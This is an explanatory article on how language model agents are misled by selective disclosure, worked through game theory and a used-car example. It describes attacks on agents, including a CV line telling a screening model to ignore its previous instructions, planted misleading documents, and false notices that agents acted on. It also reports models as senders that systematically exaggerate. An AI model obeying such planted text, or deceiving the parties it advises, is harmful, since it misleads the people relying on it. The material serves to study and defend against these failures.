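# How vulnerable language model agents are to strategic information disclosure by other agents

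## What it means for an agent to be misled by selective information

A language model agent is a language model that takes actions towards a goal, such as buying, browsing or merging code, often on someone's behalf. Much of the information it acts on comes from parties with their own goals. Suppose a person asks an agent to buy a used car from a dealer that uses another agent to handle sales. The seller's agent has the service history and the mechanic's notes, which show the car's condition. The buyer's agent has only the price, some photographs and whatever the seller's agent chooses to write. The seller's agent can therefore use strategic disclosure, which means choosing what to say, slant or leave out in order to influence another party's decision.

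Economists model the situation as a game between a sender, who has private information and sends a message, and a receiver, who reads the message and acts. The receiver's belief about the car is called its prior before it reads the message and its posterior afterwards. The sender's bias is the gap between the action it wants the receiver to take and the action that is best for the receiver, and this bias is what makes the message suspect. There is no gap if the car is sound and the price fair, since both sides want the sale. If the car is bad, the seller still wants the sale but the buyer would do better to walk away, and the buyer's agent cannot tell which case it is in.

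An agent can be misled without being lied to. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning is false. A message is deceptive if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have, and it is damaging if another choice by the sender would have led the receiver to a better decision. By these definitions, a seller can deceive a buyer using only true statements, and a lie may deceive nobody if the receiver fully expects it.

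In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested how far true statements alone can mislead a model. Their system selected and ordered factual posts about six news events to suggest a rumour that no single post established. In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death, and the model reading them concluded that he was the first victim. Twelve of the fourteen models accepted the suggested rumour in more than 65% of runs. This figure measures unsupported conclusions rather than harmful actions.

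### Three ways to steer a receiver

The seller's agent can write that the car "drives beautifully". No document can verify this claim, the seller gives up nothing by making it, and nobody will hold the seller to it. Economists call such messages cheap talk, and senders naturally tend to exaggerate in them.

If the buyer's agent can check anything the seller says about an accident record, the seller gains little by lying but can still say nothing. This is verifiable disclosure, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* summarises as the assumption that agents can withhold information but cannot lie. The receiver then has to decide what to infer from the seller's silence.

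The dealer can also choose a test for every car on the lot and promise to publish each result before it knows anything about a particular car. A lenient test that passes all the sound cars and many bad ones will produce genuine certificates that still sell bad cars. In Bayesian persuasion, a sender influences a receiver by committing in advance to a rule for what the receiver will learn. It belongs to information design, the general study of who should learn what in order to bring about chosen decisions. According to *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024), a sender who can commit in this way does at least as well as in any equilibrium of cheap talk, disclosure or signalling.

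*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) fits cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and Bayesian persuasion into one model. The model varies whether the sender can misreport freely or only conceal information. It also varies ρ, the probability that the message comes from a plan the sender announced in advance rather than one it privately revised after learning the facts. When ρ is 0, the model is cheap talk if the sender can misreport freely and verifiable disclosure if it can only conceal. When ρ is 1 and the sender can misreport freely, the model is Bayesian persuasion. Most real listings mix checkable and uncheckable claims, and *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) models that mixture in a game called MixTalk.

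### The line between misleading content and prompt injection

Prompt injection is a different way to mislead a model. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines it as a third party inserting malicious instructions into the conversation. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. This works because language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data. An applicant who inflates a job title or leaves out a dismissal does not depend on that weakness, because a model with a perfect boundary would still have to decide how much of the CV to believe.

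A Google DeepMind taxonomy of attacks on agents draws a similar distinction. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, it classes commands hidden in a page's code as "content injection" and emotive or authoritative-sounding content as "semantic manipulation". The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, so that detecting one becomes as hard as detecting a lie.

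Wording is therefore a poor test of whether content is an injection. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an injection as an attempt to influence a decision that the content's source has no authority to determine. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and names the platform's order record as the basis for the refund. The refund authorised in the record is $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in the evidence. That claim is an injection even if it contains no command. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, a false story about the damage would have been misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

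By this test, the seller's description of the car is usually misinformation at worst, since the seller is an obvious source on the car's condition. If the buyer had told its agent to rely on an independent inspection report for the condition, a message from the seller contradicting the report would go beyond misinformation. The difference matters for defence because a filter that looks for planted commands won't catch an overgenerous description. As Zhang and colleagues observe, detecting misinformation usually takes independent evidence.

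### The car in numbers

Suppose the car is good with probability 0.5. A good car is worth 10 to the buyer, a bad one is worth 0, and the price is 7. The seller's agent always says "good" about a good car, and says it 60% of the time about a bad one.

Out of 100 such cars, 50 are good and all of them get the label. Of the 50 bad ones, 30 get it too. So 80 cars carry the claim and 50 of those deserve it. Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

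P(good | "good") = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625

The claim is informative, since it raises the probability that the car is good from 0.5 to 0.625, but it doesn't justify buying. A car with a 0.625 chance of being worth 10 is worth 6.25 on average, so a buyer who pays 7 loses 0.75 on average. A face-value receiver, which believes the literal content of a message and infers nothing from silence, is certain the car is good and expects to gain 3.

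Buying is worthwhile only if the probability of a good car exceeds 0.7. Fréchette and colleagues call this cut-off the persuasion threshold, and it depends on the losses from the two possible mistakes. Buying a bad car loses 7 and passing up a good one forgoes 3, so the threshold is 7 / (7 + 3) = 0.7. This seller's claim that a car is good raises the probability above 0.7 only if the seller calls fewer than three in seven (about 43%) of its bad cars good.

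### Vulnerability, credulity and over-scepticism

An agent's vulnerability to a sender is how much less it earns than it would with the best response to that sender. The best response is what a receiver would do if it knew the sender's rule for choosing messages and made the best use of that knowledge. Against the seller above, the best response is to refuse every car and earn 0. The face-value receiver buys 80 of every 100 cars and loses 0.75 on each, an average loss of 0.6 per car offered, so its vulnerability is 0.6.

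Suppose instead that a more honest seller calls only 20% of its bad cars good. The posterior probability that a car is good, given the seller's claim, rises to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83, and buying on the claim is now correct. The average payoffs per car offered are as follows.

| Receiver | Seller who calls 60% of bad cars good | Seller who calls 20% of bad cars good |
|---|---|---|
| Takes every claim at face value | −0.6 | +0.8 |
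| Ignores every claim | 0 | 0 |
| Best response | 0 | +0.8 |

An agent that ignores every claim is safe from the first seller because, as Sobel points out, a receiver that ignores messages cannot be deceived. But with the second seller it forgoes 0.8 per car, more than the face-value receiver loses to the first. This is over-scepticism, which means giving a message less weight than it deserves and so losing useful information. Like gullibility, it counts as a failure because it leaves the agent's owner poorer than necessary. Mahmud and colleagues measure a version of it, which they call "paranoia", by how often a receiver rejects true claims.

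The gap to the best response cannot distinguish these failures on its own, so the agent's payoff must also be compared with what it would have earned without a message. In the car example, that payoff is 0, because a prior of 0.5 does not justify paying 7. The face-value receiver earns less than 0 when it meets the first seller, so the message has left it worse off, while the over-sceptical receiver still earns 0. This comparison also separates being misled from being bad at the task, since an agent that picks poor cars unaided will have a large gap to the best response whatever the seller writes.

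Some experiments include this baseline. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) added one misleading document to the material that research agents consulted, and the average rate at which their reports adopted the false conclusion rose from 0% to 54.7%. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without advice, with helpful advice and with harmful advice. An agent's success without advice was a poor predictor of its success under harmful advice (correlation 0.28, not statistically significant). This result comes from only 18 pairings of model and task, so it cannot rule out a moderate link, but it is reason enough not to infer resistance to harmful advice from a capability score.

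A receiver is credulous if it gives a message more weight than the sender's incentives and record warrant, whether or not this lowers its payoff. The face-value buyer is credulous towards both sellers, since it is certain when it should be 62.5% or 83% confident, but it loses only by believing the first. Credulity lowers the receiver's payoff when it pushes the receiver's belief across the threshold for action. In laboratory experiments that Fréchette and colleagues review, human receivers also trusted cheap talk too much and were not suspicious enough of silence.

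Actions and payoffs are a safer measure of whether an agent has been misled than its beliefs, because an agent can act on claims it distrusts or do well despite being credulous. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash carried out 48% of a set of false logistics notices despite giving them a mean credibility score of 1.70, which the paper describes as expressed distrust. The model could not have checked the notices, and it refused every attack that asked for credentials or payment, so the lapse was confined to one kind of request. An evaluation of only the model's stated opinions would have missed it. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found that uninformed bargainers were mildly credulous but still took the larger share of the gains from trade.

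A vigilant agent avoids both credulity and over-scepticism by adjusting its trust in a message to the speaker's motives and competence. Drawing on the psychology of learning from others, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* that neither trusting every source blindly nor dismissing them all works when only some are reliable.

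Nobody can compute the best response when messages are free text, so Mahmud and colleagues use the best-performing receiver observed against the same sender in the same episode as the benchmark. This benchmark can be too low, because all the receivers may share a weakness, or too high, because the best performer may have been lucky.

### Where agents meet interested senders

Used-car sales are one of several settings where one party can disclose information selectively. Mahmud and colleagues describe insurers that screen claims with AI agents while hospitals use language models to write more persuasive ones, and they see recruitment moving the same way, with an applicant's agent deciding which parts of a profile to show. In shopping, the sender is whoever wrote the listing. Robinson and colleagues used listings from Facebook Marketplace and Kijiji, including real scams that the platforms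 later removed. In code review, the contributor who proposes a change usually knows more about what it does than the agent deciding whether to merge it.

A result from any of these settings applies to the models tested and may not hold for others. OpenAI reports that models became less vulnerable to crude planted instructions as they grew smarter, and that attackers changed their methods in response. But more capable models are not always more vigilant. Wu and colleagues compared models with a rational benchmark for discounting advice from sources that have a stake in the outcome. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, followed the benchmark less reliably than non-reasoning ones. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found their bargaining pattern in five models but not in the smaller Qwen3-8B, and suspect that it depends partly on capability.

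The finding of Hu and colleagues is more likely to last because it held across fourteen models from four families. But one older model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote all the misleading feeds, so the experiment did not test how well a stronger model could mislead a stronger reader.

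## Costless claims from a sender with a known bias

Suppose a garage inspects a car and learns how much work it needs. The owner's agent must decide how much work to pay for, with only the garage's advice to go on. The garage wants the owner to buy slightly more work than the car needs, but not vastly more, because an absurd bill would lose it a customer. Its advice is cheap talk, but the agent knows the direction and size of the garage's bias.

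Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a receiver can learn from a biased sender's costless claims. In every equilibrium of their model, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own, the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the sender can reveal.

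### The model and its intervals

Let ω be the amount of work the car needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The garage sees ω and sends a message. The agent reads the message and chooses an amount of work, a. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between a and its own ideal:

receiver's loss = (a − ω)²

sender's loss = (a − ω − b)²

The number b is the sender's bias, which both sides know. The receiver's ideal action is ω and the sender's is ω + b.

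When b = 0.08 and a car needs 0.50, the garage gets exactly what it wants by reporting 0.58 if the agent believes whatever number it reads. An agent that expects this subtracts 0.08, a garage that expects the subtraction reports 0.66, and the adjustments never settle. As long as the agent's action closely tracks the reported number, the garage gains by shifting the number a little.

Vague reporting can be a stable equilibrium. If the agent distinguishes only between "a little work" and "a lot", a garage that exaggerates may lead the agent to buy far more work than even the garage wants. When the car needs almost nothing, the garage would rather have the agent buy a little than a lot, so it has no reason to misreport.

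In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues (2026) derive the positions of the intervals and use them to judge language models as senders. In their derivation, the points t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂, …, t_N = 1 divide the scale into N intervals. A receiver that knows only that ω lies in interval j minimises its expected loss by choosing the midpoint, a_j = (t_{j−1} + t_j) / 2.

Now consider a sender whose ω falls exactly on the boundary t_j. It must be indifferent between reporting the interval below and the interval above. If it preferred the upper one, senders just below the boundary would prefer it too, and the boundary would not hold. Its ideal action, t_j + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two actions on offer:

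t_j + b = (a_j + a_{j+1}) / 2

Putting in the midpoints gives

t_j + b = (t_{j−1} + 2t_j + t_{j+1}) / 4

and multiplying by four and rearranging gives

t_{j+1} − t_j = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The sender is always tempted to report a higher interval, and that temptation goes away only if the higher interval's midpoint is well above the boundary. An upward-biased sender can therefore be fairly precise when reporting low values but has to be vague about high ones.

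The same rule limits the number of intervals. If the first has length ℓ, the N lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. The first length is positive only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1, and the largest whole number that satisfies this condition is

N(b) = ⌈−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

For b = 0.08, the square root of 26 is about 5.10, half of that is 2.55, and subtracting a half leaves 2.05, which rounds up to 3 intervals. The first has length (1 − 2 × 0.08 × 3 × 2) / 3, or 0.013. Each later interval is 0.32 longer than the one before, so the other two have lengths 0.333 and 0.653. The boundaries are at 0.013 and 0.347, and the receiver's three actions are 0.007, 0.180 and 0.673. The garage can credibly convey only "next to nothing", "up to about a third" or "more than a third". A garage whose car sits on the boundary at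 0.347 would most like the receiver to choose 0.427, which is equally far from 0.180 and 0.673.

A bias of 8% of the scale may sound small, but it destroys most of the information. The average squared error within an interval of length ℓ is ℓ²/12, and ω lands in that interval with probability ℓ, so the receiver's expected loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over the intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues give these values for the equilibrium with the most intervals:

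| Bias b | Intervals | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss | Sender's loss if the receiver knew ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |

The vagueness also hurts the sender, which loses 0.0496 at a bias of 0.12 but would lose only 0.0144 if the receiver knew the truth. The sender cannot fix this by promising to be exact, because if the receiver believed the promise, the sender would gain by slightly overstating the number.

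### Babbling

The model always has another equilibrium, called babbling, in which messages carry no information. The sender gains nothing by making its messages informative if the receiver ignores them, and the receiver is right to ignore uninformative messages. The receiver then acts on its prior, choosing 0.5, and loses 1/12, or 0.0833, on average. Equilibria also exist with every smaller number of intervals, so at b = 0.08 there can be one, two or three intervals. Once b reaches 0.25, babbling is the only equilibrium.

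Too much scepticism partly justifies itself through babbling, where the sender's messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Once a receiver stops listening, the sender has no reason to be informative, so the receiver cannot discover that it is missing anything.

Where the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, all equilibria give the same payoffs as babbling, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. The notes also state that a sender that wants the same thing whatever the truth is must be indifferent between all the messages it sends in equilibrium. The used-car dealer who wants a sale whether the car is good or bad is such a sender. If calling a car "good" made a sale more likely, the dealer would say it about every car. The more honest seller in the earlier example, who called only 20% of bad cars good, was therefore passing up profitable lies. The seller's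 restraint must come from something outside a single round of cheap talk, such as conscience or a reputation to protect.

### People tell more and believe more than the theory allows

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003; journal version 2006) tested these predictions on students at UCLA. The sender saw a secret number, which was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal probability, and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the secret number, and senders earned most when the receiver's choice exceeded it by the bias, which everyone knew. No two students were paired more than once, so they couldn't build trust with a partner. After each round, both saw the secret number and the payoffs.

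The four biases covered the theory's range of outcomes. A bias of 0.5 permits complete honesty, 1.2 and 2 permit two intervals, and 4 permits only babbling. Cai and Wang measured the messages' informativeness by the correlation between the secret number and the message, and the receivers' trust by the correlation between the message and the action.

| Bias | Number and message: predicted | Actual | Message and action: predicted | Actual |
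|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

Communication fell as the sender's bias rose, consistent with the theory. But at every bias except the smallest, senders revealed more information and receivers relied more on the messages than they would in the most informative equilibrium.

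On average, receivers discounted the senders' messages, but by too little. With a bias of 4, senders chose the message "9" in 332 of 580 rounds. In those rounds the secret number averaged 5.96 and the receivers' action averaged 6.61, so receivers made about four-fifths of the needed correction. They did worse with the message "5", where the secret number averaged 3.25 and the action averaged 4.29.

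Because of this shortfall, receivers facing a bias of 4 earned 65.84 points a round on average, less than the 71.59 they could have expected by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Experience did not help, and in a session of 31 rounds, receivers' average earnings fell from 67.76 points in the first five rounds to 61.60 in the last six. To see whether receivers were simply deferring to experts, Cai and Wang also ran a version in which senders had the right number only about 90% of the time, and receivers trusted them about as much.

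Cai and Wang explained the pattern with a level-k model, which assumes that people reason a limited number of steps from a starting point of literal honesty. A level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes it. A level-1 sender expects to be believed, so it reports the number it wants the receiver to choose. A level-1 receiver expects this and corrects for it. A level-2 sender always says "9", and a level-2 receiver ignores the message and chooses 5. Of the 32 students in the long session, three believed the messages when they were receivers, three corrected for the added bias, eleven ignored the messages, nine came closest to the best response to the senders they faced, and six fitted no type. Cai and Wang caution that the more sophisticated types are hard to tell apart in this game.

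They also calculated what each type of receiver could expect to earn against the actual mix of senders. A believer would earn 58.16 points, a receiver that ignores everything 71.59, a level-1 receiver 71.85, and a receiver making the best response 76.56. By the definition of vulnerability used earlier, a believer would lose 18.4 points a round compared with the best response, and a receiver that ignores everything would lose 5.0.

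The calculation also shows why equilibrium is a poor standard for judging credulity. The best response to Cai and Wang's senders was to use their messages, which a receiver in equilibrium would ignore. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, a 2026 paper on language models that exchange messages before playing a game, describes credulous receivers as overweighting biased information relative to equilibrium expectations. But a receiver that trusts messages more than it would in equilibrium may be judging its senders correctly.

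Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, looked for the source of this excess honesty by tracking senders' eyes. Caltech students played a similar game for 45 rounds, with secret numbers from 1 to 5 and biases of 0, 1 or 2. In theory, no information should get through at a bias of 2, but the correlations between number, message and action were still around 0.3. Senders looked about five times longer at the payoffs for the true number than at those for any other number, which suggests that they had trouble taking the view of a receiver who doesn't know the number. Their pupils also widened more when they told bigger lies, which could reflect either guilt or mental effort. Guilt cannot be the whole explanation, because the senders who looked most at the receivers' payoffs also deceived the most.

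Receivers gained little from this honesty. They missed the secret number in 58.5% of rounds at a bias of 1 and in 77.9% at a bias of 2, compared with 80% for blind guessing. The senders' eye movements revealed more information, which receivers could not see. A statistical model that combined these movements with the messages would have raised receivers' earnings by 16% to 21%.

Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found excess honesty in Taiwan similar to that of American students, although players came closer to equilibrium in a simpler version with three possible numbers. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reviews 25 years of such experiments and finds little or no support for the predicted intervals. Senders instead tend to add something to the true number.

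That habit may not last under competition. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private preferences sent messages to the same receiver. The senders exaggerated from the start, and exaggerated more over time until communication broke down.

### Language models as senders

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play the sender. Each model received the exact value of ω, the bias and both payoff formulas, and had to write one short message. The first, pre-registered run used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The team later added the reasoning models GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The study included 39,569 sender calls, counting the follow-up tests.

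The team scored each set of messages by how much it revealed about ω, from 0 if it revealed nothing to 1 if it identified which twentieth of the scale ω lay in. In the most informative equilibrium, the score falls from 0.53 at a bias of 0.01 to 0.18 at a bias of 0.12. The first four models scored 0.94 and 0.78 at those two biases, and across all eight models the range was 0.82 to 0.96. Like the students, the models revealed less as the bias grew, but still far more than in the most informative equilibrium.

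Almost all the messages in the first run contained a number close to the state ω plus the sender's bias. The best-fitting line for the reports was 0.035 + 0.994ω at a bias of 0.04 and 0.130 + 0.904ω at a bias of 0.12. The lower slope at 0.12 is probably partly due to models not reporting numbers above 1, though that cap alone would only lower the slope to about 0.96.

The paper's title calls such advisors truthful, but a model that reports 0.62 when it knows the answer is 0.50 is lying in Sobel's sense. The score doesn't measure this, because adding the same amount to every number doesn't change the information they carry. In level-k terms, these models are level-1 senders, which ask for the action they want as though the receiver will believe them. Their messages are informative because the lie is regular enough that anyone who knows the bias can correct for it.

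Instructions made little difference. The team tested every model with neutral instructions, instructions to maximise its own payoff and instructions that stressed honesty. Average scores under the payoff and honesty instructions differed by only a few hundredths, and which was higher depended on the method of analysis. Misunderstanding is not a general explanation either. When asked to state each side's ideal action, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 15 times out of 15, GPT-4o 13 times and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 10 times. Llama was right only once, so it may just have been repeating the number it was given.

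A model might fail to use equilibrium intervals because it can't work them out or because it isn't inclined to. To separate the two, the team told each model how many intervals the equilibrium has, and nothing else. This is the share of messages that then named a correct interval:

| Model | b = 0.01 | b = 0.04 | b = 0.08 | b = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
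| GPT-5.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Each of the four earlier models | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The reasoning models could often construct the intervals, so their usual openness is at least partly due to inclination. The earlier models never constructed them, even with the hint. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ignored the hint, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 divided the scale into more pieces than instructed.

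In a control test, the team gave the models a false count, two higher than the true maximum. GPT-5.5, Kimi-K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 then named a true equilibrium interval in at most 2% of messages, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 9% to 35%. The real hint therefore did more than remind the models to think strategically. It also gave them a number that most of them did not work out themselves, or at least did not trust over the false one. The test thus reveals a reluctance to use intervals that a model can build with help, which is a weaker inclination than a reluctance to use a strategy it already knows.

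Using the intervals can also lower the sender's payoff. At a bias of 0.01, a sender loses 0.0034 in equilibrium but only 0.0001 under full revelation, so the reasoning models did worse as senders when they followed the hint. A model that is good at pursuing its own payoff might well keep sending informative messages as long as the receiver can decode them.

The receiver in this study was a statistical decoder, not a language model. It learned how a sender's numbers related to the truth from other messages by the same model under the same conditions, then estimated ω from each new message. Few real receivers have such a record. The results also depend heavily on the choice of decoder. One that used only text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a sentence's meaning, could not recover the values of the numbers and scored 0.30 on average. This is almost the same as the equilibrium average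 of 0.32, so with that decoder the same messages would have seemed to confirm the theory.

The team's pre-registered method for counting intervals also failed, because it could never return more than two, even for a perfect equilibrium sender with seven. They found and corrected the fault, but the evidence against equilibrium behaviour comes mainly from the information score and the fitted lines.

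### What it costs to believe such a sender

Suppose the bias is 0.12 and the sender always reports exactly ω + 0.12, leaving aside the cap at 1. A receiver that subtracts 0.12 recovers the truth and loses nothing. A receiver that takes the report at face value always guesses 0.12 too high and loses 0.12², or 0.0144. That is less than half of the roughly 0.035 that a receiver loses in the most informative equilibrium, where both sides are fully strategic.

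The receiver does better by believing the sender than it does in equilibrium, unless the bias b is large. Believing gives a loss of b², while the equilibrium loss with N intervals is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. For two intervals this is 1/48 + b², and with more intervals it is still greater than b². Babbling gives a loss of 1/12, which is less than b² only when b exceeds about 0.29. Suspicion increases the receiver's loss in this model because the sender responds by exaggerating further, until only vague messages are credible, whereas a sender that expects to be believed has no reason to add more than its bias.

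Credulity becomes expensive when the sender adds more than that, as these average losses show:

| Sender's report | Receiver believes it | Receiver subtracts 0.12 | Receiver ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω | 0 | 0.0144 | 0.0833 |
| ω + 0.12 | 0.0144 | 0 | 0.0833 |
| ω + 0.24 | 0.0576 | 0.0144 | 0.0833 |
| Always 1 | 0.3333 | 0.2277 | 0.0833 |

A sender that expects the receiver to subtract 0.12 will report ω + 0.24, and a face-value receiver then loses four times as much as before. A sender that wants the highest possible action, like a dealer who wants to sell every car, reports 1 whatever the truth is. A receiver that believes this report has a loss of 0.333, four times the loss from ignoring it, and subtracting 0.12 hardly helps. Cai and Wang's receivers who believed the sender were in a similar position, since the bias of 4 was half the length of the 1-to-9 scale.

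Credulity therefore does the receiver little harm against the senders that Hasani Balyani and colleagues observed, but much more against a sender that exploits it for a larger gain than the receiver expects. The model assumes that the receiver knows the sender's bias. A shopping agent usually has to guess it, and a wrong guess can matter more than whether the agent remembers to correct for the bias.

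Real messages also scatter around ω + 0.12, so subtracting the known bias would not have recovered the truth from every message. In the first run, this scatter kept the decoder's average loss at that bias well above zero, at 0.0103, even though the decoder had learned each model's reporting patterns. That loss was still less than a third of the equilibrium loss.

### The missing test of language models as receivers

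No published experiment appears to have put a language model in the receiver's role in the Crawford–Sobel game. How far a model would correct for a stated bias in this setting is unknown and cannot be inferred from the human results.

The nearest studies do not measure how well language models discount claims from a sender with a known bias. The cheap-talk variant of MixTalk, by Mahmud and colleagues, uses language models as receivers but has no exact equilibrium to compare them with. Miceli-Barone and colleagues have a judge model rate bargainers' credulity from 0 to 4, but this rating does not measure how far a bargainer should have discounted a known bias. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), like other work on talk before a game, examines how messages affect joint play.

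*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) describes a sale game that would suit a test of receivers. A seller knows whether a product's quality is high or low and earns 1 from any sale. The buyer pays 1 for a product worth v if its quality is high and 0 if it is low, so buying makes sense only if the probability of high quality exceeds 1/v. Setting v to 10/7 gives the used-car example, with its threshold of 0.7. The game runs for several rounds, which gives a seller a reason to protect its reputation. There are separate counts of the good items the buyer purchases and the bad ones it rejects, which would help distinguish a credulous buyer, who rejects too few bad items, from an over-sceptical one, who purchases too few good ones.

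A direct test would be easy to run, since Hasani Balyani and colleagues released their senders' messages along with the true values, and the possible behaviours lead to clearly different choices. Given a bias of 0.12 and a report of 0.70, a receiver that takes the report at face value chooses 0.70, one that subtracts the bias chooses 0.58, and one that ignores the message chooses 0.50. A receiver that assumes equilibrium play, and so takes the report to mean that the value lies in the upper interval, chooses 0.63. Because subtraction is trivial for a language model, a harder and more useful version would leave the bias unstated and let the receiver infer it from the sender's past reports.

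## Omitted facts and what a receiver should infer from silence

In verifiable disclosure, a car dealer's agent can withhold pages of the service history but cannot falsify them. The buyer's agent can therefore trust any pages it receives, but it has to decide what to infer from missing ones. The dealer may not have them, or may have read them and decided not to share them.

Under certain conditions, a receiver should assume the worst about any fact the sender omits. This classic answer comes from two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*.

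### How silence unravels

Suppose a car's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, with each value equally likely. The seller knows the number and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing. The buyer pays a price equal to the quality it expects, so the seller wants that expectation to be as high as possible.

A buyer that infers nothing from silence values an undocumented car at 3, the average of all five qualities. Sellers of 4s and 5s earn more by proving their cars' quality, so only 1s, 2s and 3s stay undocumented, and their average is 2. Once the buyer realises this, it pays 2 for an undocumented car, so the seller of a 3 also discloses. The remaining undocumented cars are 1s and 2s, worth 1.5 on average, so the seller of a 2 discloses as well. That leaves only sellers of 1s, who get 1 whether or not they disclose.

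Economists call this process unraveling. In equilibrium, the buyer learns every car's quality even though no law requires disclosure, and assumes that a silent seller has the worst car. The steps are reasoning that both sides could complete before the first sale.

The argument holds only if proof is easy to provide, the buyer knows that the seller has it, and the buyer draws the right conclusion when the seller doesn't show it. Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that the buyer must also have finely graded choices, such as what price to set, rather than only the choice to accept or refuse.

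Suppose, for example, that the price is fixed at 2.5 on the same scale. If every seller stays silent, the expected quality is 3, so the buyer buys and gains 0.5 on average. The seller of a 5 has no reason to disclose, because it already has the sale. If every seller disclosed, the buyer would refuse the 1s and 2s and gain 0.9 per car offered. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium here, but so is universal silence, in which the buyer reasons correctly and still gains 0.4 less per car than under full disclosure. An agent that merges or rejects a code change, or approves or refuses an insurance claim, faces the same yes-or-no choice.

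### When the sender may have nothing to show

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that the sender always has evidence. Suppose the car's quality, θ, is now equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the seller has proof of θ with probability 0.5. A seller without proof must stay silent and cannot show that it lacks proof.

A seller with proof compares θ with t, the value the receiver places on a silent seller's car. It discloses if θ is above t and otherwise hides the proof. Silence can therefore come from

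- sellers without proof, who have probability 0.5 and average quality 0.5
- sellers with proof of a quality below t, who have probability 0.5t and average quality t/2

The receiver's estimate after silence is the average quality of these sellers, weighted by their probabilities. In equilibrium this estimate must equal t:

t = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5t × t/2) / (0.5 + 0.5t) = (1 + t²) / (2 + 2t)

Multiplying out gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Informed sellers whose cars are worth less than 0.414 stay silent, and the receiver values every silent seller's car at 0.414.

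Unraveling stops there because buyers can't tell the uninformed sellers from those hiding a low value. A seller whose car is worth 0.40 would gain by separating itself from the worst cars, but disclosure would also separate it from the uninformed sellers, whose cars average 0.5. Only about 29% of silent sellers are hiding anything, so a buyer should lower its estimate only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.414.

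If the chance of holding proof is p, the same steps give t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Chance that the sender has evidence | Right estimate after silence | Share of silent senders who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.487 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.414 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.240 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.091 | 90% |

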